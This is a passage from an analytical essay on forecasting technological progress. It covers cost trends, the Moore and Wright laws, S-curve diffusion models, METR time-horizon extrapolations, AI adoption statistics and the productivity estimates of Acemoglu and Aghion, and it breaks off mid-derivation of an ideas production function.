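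Farmer and Lafond did not model structural breaks separately, although several of the cost records contain clear ones. The hindcasts include those years, so the measured errors include the effect of the breaks. Farmer and Lafond conclude that breaks were not so large or so common that they made forecasting impossible. In a further test that supports this conclusion, forecasts became more accurate as the record grew from four yearly changes to 16. If drifts changed often, old data would mislead forecasters, and a short record would work better than a long one.

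The selection of technologies weakens this conclusion. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to decide whether it had improved enough to include, but a forecaster early in the record would not have known whether it would improve. They excluded nuclear electricity, which became two to three times as expensive over the period they show. For several decades, experts' forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. The hindcasts therefore measure how predictable progress is in technologies that turned out to improve, not how often promising technologies fail to improve.

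Forecasts of successful technologies can also be too cautious. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a comparison of forecasts for six energy technologies in which both experts and statistical models underestimated progress. Farmer and Lafond estimated a 5% chance that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

### Time or production

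Moore's law describes progress as a function of time. Under Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. Governments and companies can choose how much to produce, so if Wright's law is correct and production causes the fall in cost, a forecaster needs to predict those choices.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six formulas in hindcasts of 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula in which cost depends only on the current year's production did worse over short periods. Another formula, combining time with cumulative production, fitted past data well, but its extra term had mostly fitted noise, and it predicted later data so badly that they dropped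 it from the comparison.

Moore's law, which relates cost to time, and Wright's law, which relates cost to cumulative production, are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially, as the engineer Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. If cost is proportional to e^(−at) and cumulative production is proportional to e^(gt), then cost is also proportional to cumulative production raised to the power −a/g. For solar panels, a is about 0.121 and g is about 0.318, so the exponent is −0.38. Cumulative production doubles every 2.2 years, and cost falls 23% with each doubling. Forecasts based on the two laws will match as long as production keeps growing at the same rate.

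Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts if someone changes the growth rate of cumulative production. Suppose governments withdraw their support for solar power and cumulative production then grows by 17% a year instead of 37%. Moore's law still predicts that the cost after ten years will be 30% of its starting level, while Wright's law predicts 55%.

Past data rarely contain such changes. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the comparison with 51 technologies and found that Wright's law was only slightly more accurate. That small advantage is hard to interpret because their hindcasts with Wright's law used actual future production, which a real forecaster would have had to predict. They point out that the effect of production on cost would be easier to estimate if production fluctuated a lot, but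 that in most industries cumulative production follows a smooth exponential curve. They also stress that nobody had established that production causes costs to fall.

Falling costs could instead cause production to grow, since people buy more of a product when it becomes cheaper. Suppose that costs fall by 5% a year for reasons unrelated to production. Buyers respond by purchasing 5% more each year, and rising incomes increase demand by another 5% a year, so production grows by about 10% a year. A forecaster who fits Wright's law to these figures will find that each doubling of production cuts costs by 29%. But production has no effect on costs in this example, so a government that subsidised the product to increase production would not reduce them.

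### Evidence from the Second World War

To separate the two effects, researchers need a case in which production changed sharply for reasons other than price. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, found one in American military production during the Second World War. US defence spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942, and the armed forces ordered what they needed for the fighting with little regard for cost. A War Department review board wrote in 1943 that in war "the criterion is not low costs but victory".

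Production also fell again before the war ended, which helps distinguish the effect of experience from that of time. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and reached a peak of 400 a month that September. By the spring of 1944, output had dropped sharply. But the hours workers needed to build each car kept falling, which suggests that accumulated experience mattered more than the current scale of production.

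For each of its three datasets, the study estimated how much costs fell with every doubling of cumulative production and how much they fell each month regardless of production.

| Data | Fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production | Share of the total fall that went with time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour hours for 152 series of aircraft, ships and vehicles | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 4% | 60% |
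| Contract prices in seven branches of the War Department | 7% | 54% |

Experience and time therefore each account for about half of the fall in costs. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, the version published in 2022, also describes the two effects as roughly similar.

The evidence is strongest for labour hours. In the contract prices, the effect of experience disappears if each branch is allowed its own trend, although the data are too sparse to rule out the original estimate. The results also depend on how much of each product manufacturers had made before the war. The researchers often had to guess this, and plausible guesses raise the share attributed to time to as much as 70%. Results also varied widely between products. Kazuhiro Mishina's earlier study of a single Boeing plant found that productivity stopped improving when production was cut back, the opposite of what happened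 with Ford's armoured car.

Higher demand can lower costs in ways other than giving producers more practice. Ilzetzki (2024) found in *Learning by necessity* that wartime plants responded to surging orders by improving production methods, outsourcing work and reducing absenteeism, mainly when they were already short of capacity. Managers chose these changes under pressure and might not have made them if their machines had been idle.

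The half of the fall that went with time also depended on human decisions, so the result doesn't show that half of the progress would have happened whatever anyone did. In this study, time stands for everything that lowered costs without being specific to a product, which may include new machinery and knowledge from other industries. It may also include some of the effect of research on each product, because the researchers had no monthly figures for that research. During the war, governments and companies were making unusually large investments in research and machinery.

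If the same even split applied to solar panels, the slowdown in production described above would leave their cost at about 40% of its starting level after ten years, between the two laws' forecasts. Nobody knows whether the wartime split applies to solar panels or AI chips, but the study gives a reason to doubt any forecast in which a large change in spending has no effect on progress, or in which spending explains all of it.

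### How chipmakers kept to a trend

Coordination between companies can also make a trend steadier. The semiconductor industry's roadmap shows how the self-fulfilling prophecy Gordon Moore described worked.

A new generation of chips requires new machines, materials and design software, which come from different companies. A chipmaker can't move to smaller transistors until a supplier has built a machine that can print them, and the supplier doesn't want to spend years developing one unless chipmakers will be ready to buy it. In 1992 the US Semiconductor Industry Association brought the companies together to agree on a schedule. Their roadmap listed the feature sizes each future generation would need, the year it was due, and the problems nobody yet knew how to solve. Companies and researchers could then work on those problems years in advance. Industry groups from Europe, Japan, South Korea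 and Taiwan later joined the effort, which continued until 2016.

Publishing the roadmap's schedule may also have made it wrong, by encouraging rival companies to get ahead of it. The 1994 edition expected chips with features of 0.18 micrometres in 2001, but manufacturers had them in production by 1999, and the roadmap moved its later dates forward.

It is unclear how much the roadmap contributed. Transistor costs had been falling exponentially for decades before 1992, so it cannot have started the trend. It may have made progress more regular, because a company that misses a shared target has a reason to catch up, which would keep shocks from accumulating as they do in a random walk. The figures from Farmer and Lafond give mixed support for this. Transistor costs fluctuated less than their relationship predicts for a technology improving that fast, with a K of 0.24 rather than about 0.40.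 But the cost of memory chips, which the roadmap also covered, fluctuated about as much as predicted.

The past record of a coordinated trend contains few large shocks, so a forecast range calculated from it will be too narrow if the companies stop coordinating. A forecaster cannot see this risk from the record alone.

### The same method applied to AI

Researchers at Oxford developed many of the methods described above. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of their work on performance curves, which show how a technology's cost or performance changes. Their institute, INET Oxford, describes a new programme that will study how quickly AI tools spread and how their capabilities improve.

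METR's time horizons already allow a simple test of trend extrapolation. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, had a horizon of about 40 minutes. The table projects that horizon forward using each of METR's three doubling times and compares the results with the horizons of two later models, Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026.

| Doubling time | Forecast for November 2025 | Forecast for February 2026 |
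|---|---|---|
| 196 days (fit to 2019–2025) | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours |
| 131 days (fit to 2023 onwards) | 4.3 hours | 6.4 hours |
| 89 days (fit to 2024 onwards) | 10.5 hours | 18.5 hours |
| METR's measurement | 5.3 hours | 14.5 hours |

The longest doubling time gives forecasts that are much too low. For November 2025, the middle one comes closest, but this isn't a proper hindcast, because METR's fits included Opus 4.5. February 2026 is a fairer test, because METR had published the doubling times before Opus 4.6 came out, and the shortest one comes closest there. However, METR's first 95% interval for Opus 4.6's horizon was 6 to 98 hours, which excludes only the forecast from the longest doubling time.

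Later measurements can't show which of the faster rates is right, because METR's tasks don't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The 196-day doubling time would have implied a horizon of only about four hours by May 2026. Forecasters of solar prices don't have this problem, because they can measure the price of a panel however low it falls.

Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in its capability index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. It fitted a line with one bend to the scores of the best models, which improved almost twice as fast after the bend, in April 2024, as before it. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering. A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so a better fit alone would be weak evidence. A real change is more likely because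 two different measures accelerated at about the same time, though both depend on some of the same models.

### Break or ordinary fluctuation

Whether this acceleration counts as a structural break depends on how much AI progress normally fluctuates. The horizon grew eightfold between o1 and Opus 4.5, while the 196-day trend implied 3.5-fold growth. If K were 0.3, a forecaster with five yearly changes to work with, as in most of the hindcasts, would miss by at least this much only about once in 80 forecasts, and a break would be the natural explanation. If K were 1, the forecaster would miss by at least this much almost half the time.

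Six years of data are not enough to estimate the volatility K well. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold a year, and at that rate the relationship Farmer and Lafond found between speed and volatility gives a K of about 1. That relationship may not hold here, because none of their 53 technologies improved that fast and they measured costs rather than the length of tasks.

If the trend has not changed, the best estimate comes from the whole record, and the horizon should grow about 3.6-fold over the following year. If the trend broke in 2024, the forecaster should use only the data since then, which imply 17-fold growth. Under the correlated model, if 63% of the recent surprise carried over, growth would be about sixfold in the following year and would then return to 3.6-fold.

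Growth in AI chip sales, by contrast, slowed. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. A forecaster who extended the 2023 rate for two years would have expected 36-fold growth, but actual growth was about sixfold. That forecast would have relied on a single year of growth, and the formula gives a larger factor for such a short record. With one past change (m = 1), the two-year factor is 6, compared with 2.4 with ten past changes.

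So capability accelerated at roughly the same time as growth in a major input slowed. A forecaster therefore can't infer from chip sales alone whether capability growth will speed up or slow down. Whitfill and colleagues may still be right that compute drives the time horizon, because companies use chips to run models as well as to train them, and a new training method can raise capability without more hardware. The lag between chip sales and the total stock of chips is unlikely to explain the whole difference. When sales growth drops from sixfold to 2.5-fold a year, the stock grows about threefold in the first year and 2.7-fold in the second, so most of the slowdown reaches the stock quickly.

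### Why the AI record is weaker evidence

Farmer and Lafond could trust their error ranges because they had tested their method on 53 technologies and seen how often it failed. AI has only one history, so forecasters can't run the same test on it. The nearest substitute is to assume that AI behaves like those technologies, but that is what they need the evidence to show. The short length of the AI record is a smaller weakness, since Farmer and Lafond used only six years of data in each hindcast.

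METR has tested many models, but this doesn't make up for having only one history of AI progress to study. Ten models released in the same year give a better estimate of that year's level, but very little information about how much the rate of progress changes from year to year, which determines how quickly forecasts become unreliable. The best models also come from a few companies that copy each other's methods. After OpenAI showed that reasoning models worked, its rivals soon built their own, so one discovery affected most of the leading models at around the same time.

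A smooth trend across several AI companies' results isn't strong evidence that progress is robust, since the companies may all slow down together. Some of the 53 technologies also have few producers, but a forecaster can at least compare chemicals, consumer goods and electronics, where setbacks often have different causes.

Time horizons are also a less stable measure than solar capacity. A watt of solar capacity meant much the same in 2013 as in 1980. Farmer and Lafond warn that other products are harder to compare over time, such as televisions, which improved greatly in quality while their prices fell. Time horizons are closer to televisions in this respect. When METR revised its tasks, the estimated doubling time became shorter even though the AI systems had not changed. That revision alone raises the growth forecast over two years from 21-fold to 48-fold.

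## Adoption curves and what adoption does to output

A technology can improve quickly and still have little effect if few people use it. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches published the study that most economic research on diffusion builds on. It covered hybrid corn, a higher-yielding seed that American farmers adopted between the early 1930s and the 1950s. Farmers had to buy new seed every year because grain saved from a hybrid crop grew poorly.

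### How separate decisions add up to a curve

For each region, Griliches measured the share of corn land on which farmers planted hybrid seed, and fitted a logistic curve, the simplest kind of S-curve:

P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

Here K is the ceiling, b is the speed, and a determines when the spread begins. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes 4.39/b years. In Iowa b was about 1, so this took a little over four years. In Alabama b was about half as large, so it took nearly nine years. The spread also started roughly a decade later in Alabama.

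Griliches explained most of these differences by profit. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each region, and seed companies began where they expected to sell the most. Farmers then switched faster, and more of them eventually switched, where the new seed added more to their income. Sociologists objected that farmers also copied their neighbours. *Innovation and Diffusion* (Hall, 2004) reviews the dispute and concludes that profit and copying probably both mattered, but that economic factors alone explained the differences between states quite well.

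A forecaster who knew how profitable hybrid corn would be in Alabama could have predicted roughly how fast it would spread there, without knowing what any particular farmer would do. The starting date was harder to predict because it depended on breeders and seed companies, who were far fewer than the farmers.

Hall points out that people usually choose between adopting a technology now and waiting, rather than between adopting and rejecting it. Suppose a system costs $100,000 to install and lasts four years, and a company thinks it equally likely to save $60,000 a year or nothing. Installing it now brings an expected profit of $20,000. If the company waits a year and learns from others whether the system works, it gives up a year of savings but avoids paying for a failure. It then has an even chance of making $80,000 ($180,000 in savings minus the $100,000 cost) or nothing, so its expected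 profit is $40,000. Waiting is better, even though installing the system now also has a positive expected profit. But if every company waits, none of them learns whether the system works, so the pace of adoption may depend on a few that go first.

Geroski's *Models of Technology Diffusion* describes two common explanations of the S-curve. In the epidemic model, people adopt a technology once they hear about it from those who already use it. In the probit model, everyone may know about the technology, but it is worth more to some than to others. Suppose its value to different companies follows a normal distribution with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $20, and its price falls by $10 a year from $140. The share of companies for which it is worth buying then follows an S-curve, rising from 2% to 7%, 16%, 31%, 50%, 69% and 84%, even if no company copies another.

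The two models can fit the same data and still imply different policies. A publicity campaign would speed up adoption in the epidemic model but do nothing in this example, where only a lower price would help. A forecaster can extend the curve without knowing which model is right, but needs to know that to predict the effect of a subsidy.

### The Bass model and the missing ceiling

Frank Bass, a marketing researcher, proposed the best-known epidemic model in 1969. If N people have adopted a product and M people eventually will, the number of new adopters per year is

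dN/dt = (p + qN/M)(M − N)

The second bracket is the number of people who have yet to adopt, and the first is the rate at which they adopt. That rate is the sum of a constant p, for people who respond to advertising or decide on their own, and a term qN/M, for people who follow others. The qN/M term grows with the share of people who have already adopted.

A review of 213 applications of the model found averages of about 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q. At the start, 3% of the potential buyers adopt per year. As more people adopt, imitation speeds up sales, but fewer potential buyers remain. Sales peak when these two effects balance, which happens when the share of adopters is (q − p)/2q, or 46%. The time of the peak is

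t = ln(q/p)/(p + q) = ln(12.67)/0.41 ≈ 6.2 years

This calculation requires knowing p, q and M, and a forecaster who has only early sales figures can hardly estimate M. Multiplying out the brackets shows why:

dN/dt = pM + (q − p)N − (q/M)N²

While N is small, the last term is negligible, so the data can be used to estimate pM and q − p but provide almost no information about M itself. For example, a product with a ceiling of 100 million users and the average values of p and q has the same pM (3 million) and q − p (0.35) as a product with a ceiling of 300 million, a p of 0.01 and a q of 0.36.

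| Years after launch | Users if the ceiling is 100 million | Users if the ceiling is 300 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5 million | 8.6 million |
| 4 | 23 million | 25 million |
| 6 | 44 million | 54 million |
| 10 | 81 million | 155 million |
| 15 | 97 million | 262 million |

After four years the two products differ by 8%, which ordinary noise in sales figures could easily hide. But one is less than three years from its peak in sales, and the other is almost six years away.

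The usual ways of fitting S-curves also tend to put the ceiling too low. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, simulated thousands of technologies with known ceilings and estimated those ceilings from early data. When a technology had reached 5% of its ceiling, the median estimate was only about 40% of the true value, even though the fitted equation was the one that had generated the data. The bias lasted until the technology had reached 30–40% of its ceiling. Non-linear least squares, a widely used method, had a smaller bias but was much more erratic. The middle half of its estimates ranged from a fifth of the true ceiling to 20 times as much. Estimates of the growth rate, unlike those of the ceiling, were about right throughout.

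### A common shape for 120 technologies

If a technology's own early data can't determine its ceiling, data from other technologies may help. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) compared 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and concluded that their S-curves have nearly the same shape. The thesis contains an earlier version of the study and describes the method in detail.

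The researchers began with 1,362 data series. They removed duplicates, series with fewer than ten data points, and technologies that had not reached at least 80% of their estimated ceiling. They then fitted a Bertalanffy–Richards curve, which biologists developed to describe how organisms grow. The growth rate of a technology at level Y is

r = k(1 − (Y/L)^β)

where L is the ceiling, k is the initial growth rate, and β determines how early growth slows. With β = 1 this is the logistic curve. The researchers chose β = 2/3, for which growth slows sooner. At 10% of the ceiling, a technology grows at 78% of its initial rate, compared with 90% on a logistic curve. At half the ceiling, the figures are 37% and 50%.

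After the researchers rescaled every technology to the same ceiling, midpoint and initial growth rate, this curve explained 93% of the variation. But rescaling removes most of the differences a forecaster cares about, and other values of β fitted past data about equally well. Earlier in the project, when it covered 47 technologies, Farmer told a Santa Fe Institute seminar that the shapes were remarkably universal, but he used the Gompertz curve, on which growth slows from the beginning. In the 2026 study, forecasts from the Gompertz curve were strongly biased. The evidence that technologies share some S-shaped curve is therefore much better than the evidence for this particular one.

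The researchers forecast with Bayesian statistics. They start with a broad probability distribution for the ceiling, the growth rate and the size of random shocks, based on other technologies. They then give more weight to the combinations of values that match the technology's own record. The forecast for each later year is a probability distribution that includes the uncertainty about the ceiling.

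They tested this with hindcasts that started when each technology had reached a given share of its ceiling. The table converts the thesis's logarithmic errors into factors, averaged over the later stages of diffusion. An error of 2 means the typical forecast was twice or half the true value.

| Share of ceiling reached at the time of the forecast | Bertalanffy–Richards | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
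| 5% | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Wagenvoort and colleagues say their point forecasts are typically accurate to within a factor of two, even when made at 5% of the ceiling. Judging by the figures in the thesis, this seems to slightly overstate the accuracy of forecasts made that early, but is about right from 10% onwards. The Gompertz curve has smaller errors in three of the four rows, but its early forecasts were typically only about half of what happened, so the researchers preferred a curve whose forecasts are sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

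Their probability ranges were also too narrow at first, and technologies exceeded the upper limits too often. The researchers widened the ranges by an amount they estimated from the same 120 technologies. The adjustment worked equally well when they estimated it for each technology from the others. But they had used the full records to choose β and some other settings, so the hindcasts were not completely blind.

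Solar power shows how uncertain such a forecast can be. The study gives a median of about 85 petawatt-hours a year in 2050, roughly as much as all the useful energy people consume today, with a 90% range of 18 to 290. The range is so wide because solar power is still growing almost exponentially, and its record so far is compatible with very different ceilings. In the thesis the 90% range was 13 to 470, so the limits also depend heavily on details of the method. Growth in wind power has begun to slow, and its range for 2050 is only 4 to 17.

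Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden expect much less from solar power. Their central projection is that it will supply about 20% of the world's electricity in 2050, according to Informed Infrastructure's *Computational “time machine” shows solar and wind on track for 2°C target*. Even if electricity generation doubled from its 2024 level of 31 petawatt-hours, 20% would be about 12 petawatt-hours, below the bottom of the Oxford range. In *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies*, Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026) found in hindcasts that measures based on a technology's phase of growth predicted better than fitted S-curves. Both teams have tested their methods on past data and still disagree about solar power by a factor of about seven, so a good record in hindcasts is not enough to decide which forecast to believe.

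Wagenvoort and colleagues name AI among the technologies for which such forecasts matter, and say that their method works for any technology that follows an S-curve. The thesis adds only that the method could be applied to different methods of AI, and gives no forecast for them. A forecaster would first have to decide whether to count the people who use AI, whose number has a natural limit, or the amount of work each of them gives it, which has none. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, studied about 115 technologies in over 150 countries and found that diffusion no longer follows a logistic curve once the data include how intensively people use a technology.

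### Technologies that stalled

Like Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, the study of 120 technologies is biased towards those that succeeded, as the researchers acknowledge. They got similar results when they repeated the analysis with 154 technologies, restoring series they had removed partly on their own judgement. Removing those series therefore did little harm, but the larger sample still leaves out technologies for which nobody collected data.

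Suppose a forecaster uses data on technologies that succeeded to give a new technology a 50% chance of growing at least tenfold. If one technology in four stalls at this stage and never enters the data, the true probability is 0.75 × 50%, or 37.5%. The correction could be larger or smaller, since nobody knows how many technologies are missing from the data.

The same selection may exaggerate how much diffusion has sped up. Recent technologies in the sample spread faster than old ones, but a technology from the 1990s is included only if it spread quickly enough to reach 80% of its ceiling by now.

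Nuclear power is a useful test because it succeeded for two decades and then stalled. When Wagenvoort applied the method to data up to 1974, the median forecast for 2024 was about 11,000 terawatt-hours a year, more than four times the actual figure of about 2,500. The actual figure was still inside the 95% range, near the bottom. A forecast using data up to 1984 did reasonably well, because growth had already slowed by then.

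The thesis attributes the slowdown to the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, and to the regulation and public opposition that followed. But accidents can't be the whole explanation, since American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, mostly because construction costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. France, which had little coal or oil of its own, began a large building programme in 1974 and now gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. Governments and utilities in the three countries made different choices about the same physics, and those choices largely determined the ceiling on adoption.

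The thesis points out that its forecasts are unconditional. An energy minister in 1974 could therefore have used the method to learn that nuclear power might stall, but not whether a particular safety rule or subsidy would make a stall more likely.

### Why speed differs between technologies and countries

*Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries* (Greene, Gidden and colleagues, 2026) looked for characteristics that predict how fast a technology spreads. The researchers started with 5,990 national records for 130 technologies and kept the 1,750 that fitted an S-curve well enough to measure how fast the technology spread. In the median case, a technology took 27.5 years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling.

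Newer technologies spread faster. The median time to spread fell from 44 years for a technology that came onto the market in 1743 to about seven for one from 2011. Cheap, small, short-lived and standardised technologies also spread faster than expensive, complex ones that suppliers have to adapt to each customer. Technologies that individuals buy spread faster than those that companies buy because they tend to be smaller and cheaper. Among technologies of similar unit size, those that companies buy spread faster.

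Characteristics of countries explained less. Technologies spread faster in democracies and in countries with capable governments, but neither research and development spending nor public acceptance of technology made a significant difference. These are correlations, so they don't show that reforming a country's government would speed up adoption.

No combination of characteristics explained more than 32% of the variation in speed. Some of the rest is measurement error, and some presumably comes from prices, policies and business decisions that the data don't include. A forecaster who knew everything Greene and colleagues measured would still have to allow for large differences between similar cases.

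These findings suggest that some AI products will spread faster than others. A chatbot is cheap, standardised and easy to try, like the technologies that spread fastest. An AI system that handles insurance claims has to work with a company's records, rules and staff, so it is more like the complex, customised technologies that spread slowly.

### How far AI has spread

The number of people using AI has grown extremely fast. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023 and over 800 million in October 2025. In September 2026 it reported 1.2 billion across all its products, a figure that isn't perfectly comparable with the earlier two. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October 2026, according to Alphabet, Google's parent company.

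OpenAI's number of users grew about threefold a year over the first period but only 1.5-fold a year over the second, although the company added slightly more users per month in the second. A logistic curve through the three figures levels off at about 1.4 billion users, and a Gompertz curve at about 1.9 billion. Three data points are too few to choose between the curves, and neither accounts for people who choose a rival's chatbot, or for new products that would attract people who don't use a chatbot now.

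User counts are also a poor measure of how much people use AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this point in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which argues that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between new AI methods, products that use them, people's first use of those products, and the slower changes in organisations and laws that make the products valuable. Methods can improve in months, but a hospital still has to test a product, train its staff, and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

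Factories adopted electricity in a similar way. Many owners at first replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the same shafts and belts. Productivity rose substantially only after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. This took about four decades from the first power stations, partly because owners didn't want to scrap factories that still worked.

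Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a survey by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, which found that about 40% of American adults of working age used generative AI in 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out. Personal computers reached only 20% three years after their first mass-market release. But people used generative AI for only 0.5% to 3.5% of their working hours. A computer also cost thousands of dollars, while anyone could try a chatbot for free, so the comparison doesn't show that organisations now change faster than they used to.

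Later surveys by the same economists found that 55% of adults used generative AI in August 2025, and that it accounted for 5.7% of working hours, up from 4.1% nine months earlier. That small share fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, but it grew by more than a third over the period, which is not obviously slow.

The argument is stronger for some kinds of work than for others. Safety and liability rules limit how quickly AI spreads in medicine, while a software company can adopt a coding tool in an afternoon. Institutions can also speed up adoption. Greene and colleagues found faster diffusion in countries with capable governments, and a product can spread considerably faster when a regulator approves it or a large employer requires it. Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons to expect a delay between capability and diffusion, but no way to calculate its length in a particular industry.

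### From adoption to productivity

Even a correct forecast of adoption doesn't reveal how much more an economy will produce. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu and the team of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated this with the same formula and reached results that differ tenfold. Both predicted growth in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of combined labour and capital. The formula multiplies four numbers:

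productivity gain = share of GDP from tasks AI could affect × share of those tasks worth automating × average saving in labour costs × labour's share of the cost

The calculation rests on a result by the economist Charles Hulten. If a task accounts for 1% of the economy and its cost falls by 10%, the economy can produce about 0.1% more with the same resources. The last number in the calculation adjusts for the fact that AI saves labour costs, which are only part of a task's cost. The inputs below come from MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, which shows the estimates side by side and lets readers try their own.

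| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10.3 |

Acemoglu's result is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066 over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel's is 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068, or about 0.68 points a year. Each of their inputs is larger than Acemoglu's, by at most a factor of three, and the differences multiply. Changing only Acemoglu's first input to 60% would raise his ten-year gain to about 2%.

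Such a formula should be expected to produce a gap of about this size. Suppose a forecaster knows each of three inputs to within a factor of two, with 95% confidence, and the errors are independent. The 95% range for the product then extends by a factor of 3.3 in each direction, so the upper limit is 11 times the lower one. The range is wider if the errors tend to be in the same direction, as they would be for someone who is too optimistic about AI in general.

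The estimates differ most in the share of tasks that AI could affect and the share worth automating. The share AI could affect is mainly a judgement about capability, and 2024 estimates of it may already be out of date. The share worth automating depends on prices and companies' decisions. Acemoglu took his figure of 23% for this share from a study of computer vision, which compared the cost of AI systems at the time with the wages of people who did the same work. Aghion and Bunel argued that the share would grow as computing became cheaper. Their own estimates range from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, and the lowest matches Acemoglu's.

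Adoption data offer a rough check on these forecasts. Multiplying the first two inputs gives the share of the economy's tasks in which AI would save money within ten years, which is 4.6% for Acemoglu and 30% for Aghion and Bunel. Americans already used generative AI for 5.7% of their working hours in August 2025. This makes Acemoglu's figure look cautious for a ten-year forecast but doesn't refute it, because people may use AI without saving much time, and a share of working hours isn't the same as a share of GDP.

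How soon AI use could reach 30% of working hours depends on the shape of the adoption curve. If the share keeps rising by about two percentage points a year, as it did from late 2024 to August 2025, it will reach 30% in early 2037. If it instead keeps growing at the same percentage rate, it will get there in 2029. The productivity forecast is also uncertain because the ceiling on use is unknown.

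In 2026, Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues applied a similar formula to three scenarios up to 2030. According to the MIT Stone Center's conversion of their results, AI adds 0.12 percentage points to annual productivity growth in the modest scenario, 0.51 in the substantial one and 2.1 in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, AI affects half of all tasks, and companies use it in 60% of the cases where they could.

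### Could growth reach double digits?

Some technologists expect far more growth than this, and Moll and Imas examine that possibility in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (September 2026). An economy that grows by 2% a year would need about eight more percentage points to reach 10%. To add that much every year for ten years, AI would have to cut the labour cost of every task in the economy by about three-quarters, assuming labour makes up 60% of costs as in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios. Even their extreme scenario would bring total growth to only about 4%.

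The main reason to doubt double-digit growth is that tasks depend on one another. Suppose AI does half of all work at no cost, but each product still needs the other half, which only people can do. If everyone moves to the remaining work, output doubles, because twice as many people now do it. Doubling over ten years adds 7.2% a year, which brings total growth to a little over 9%. After that the extra growth ends, because the work that people do limits output. If AI does 30% of all work instead of half, output rises by 43%, or 3.6% a year over ten years.

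This argument assumes that the list of tasks only people can do stays fixed. If AI and robots keep taking over those tasks, the bottleneck keeps moving, and if they eventually do every task, it disappears. Growth then no longer depends on the number of workers, because machines can build more machines. AI might also speed up research, which would raise productivity further.

But even full automation wouldn't guarantee double-digit growth. Suppose machines worth $100 produce $40 of output a year, and $5 worth of them wear out. If their owners reinvest a quarter of the output, which is a little more than most rich countries invest today, they add $10 of machines and lose $5, so the economy grows by 5% a year. If they reinvest half, it grows by 15%. Growth reaches 10% only if they reinvest at least 37.5%, or if the machines become cheaper or more productive. A forecaster would still need to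 predict how much of their income people will choose to invest.

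## Economic models of AI research and the choices built into them

Estimates of AI's effect on economic output have to assume how capable AI will become. Some economists and forecasters try to calculate future capability by modeling AI research as an industry that turns effort into better algorithms. AI systems now do part of this research. If their work speeds up progress, a trend line fitted to years when people did almost all the research will give forecasts that are too low.

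### From research effort to progress

Most of these models build on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Economists call it an ideas production function, because it turns research effort and existing knowledge into new knowledge. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a version equivalent to

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

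Here A is the level of technology. In AI it can stand for the efficiency of algorithms, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to reach the same capability. R is research effort, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate of A. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only 41%, because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same effort produces.

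For A to grow steadily, the rise in R^λ has to cancel the fall in A^(−β), which means that

λ × growth rate of R = β × growth rate of A

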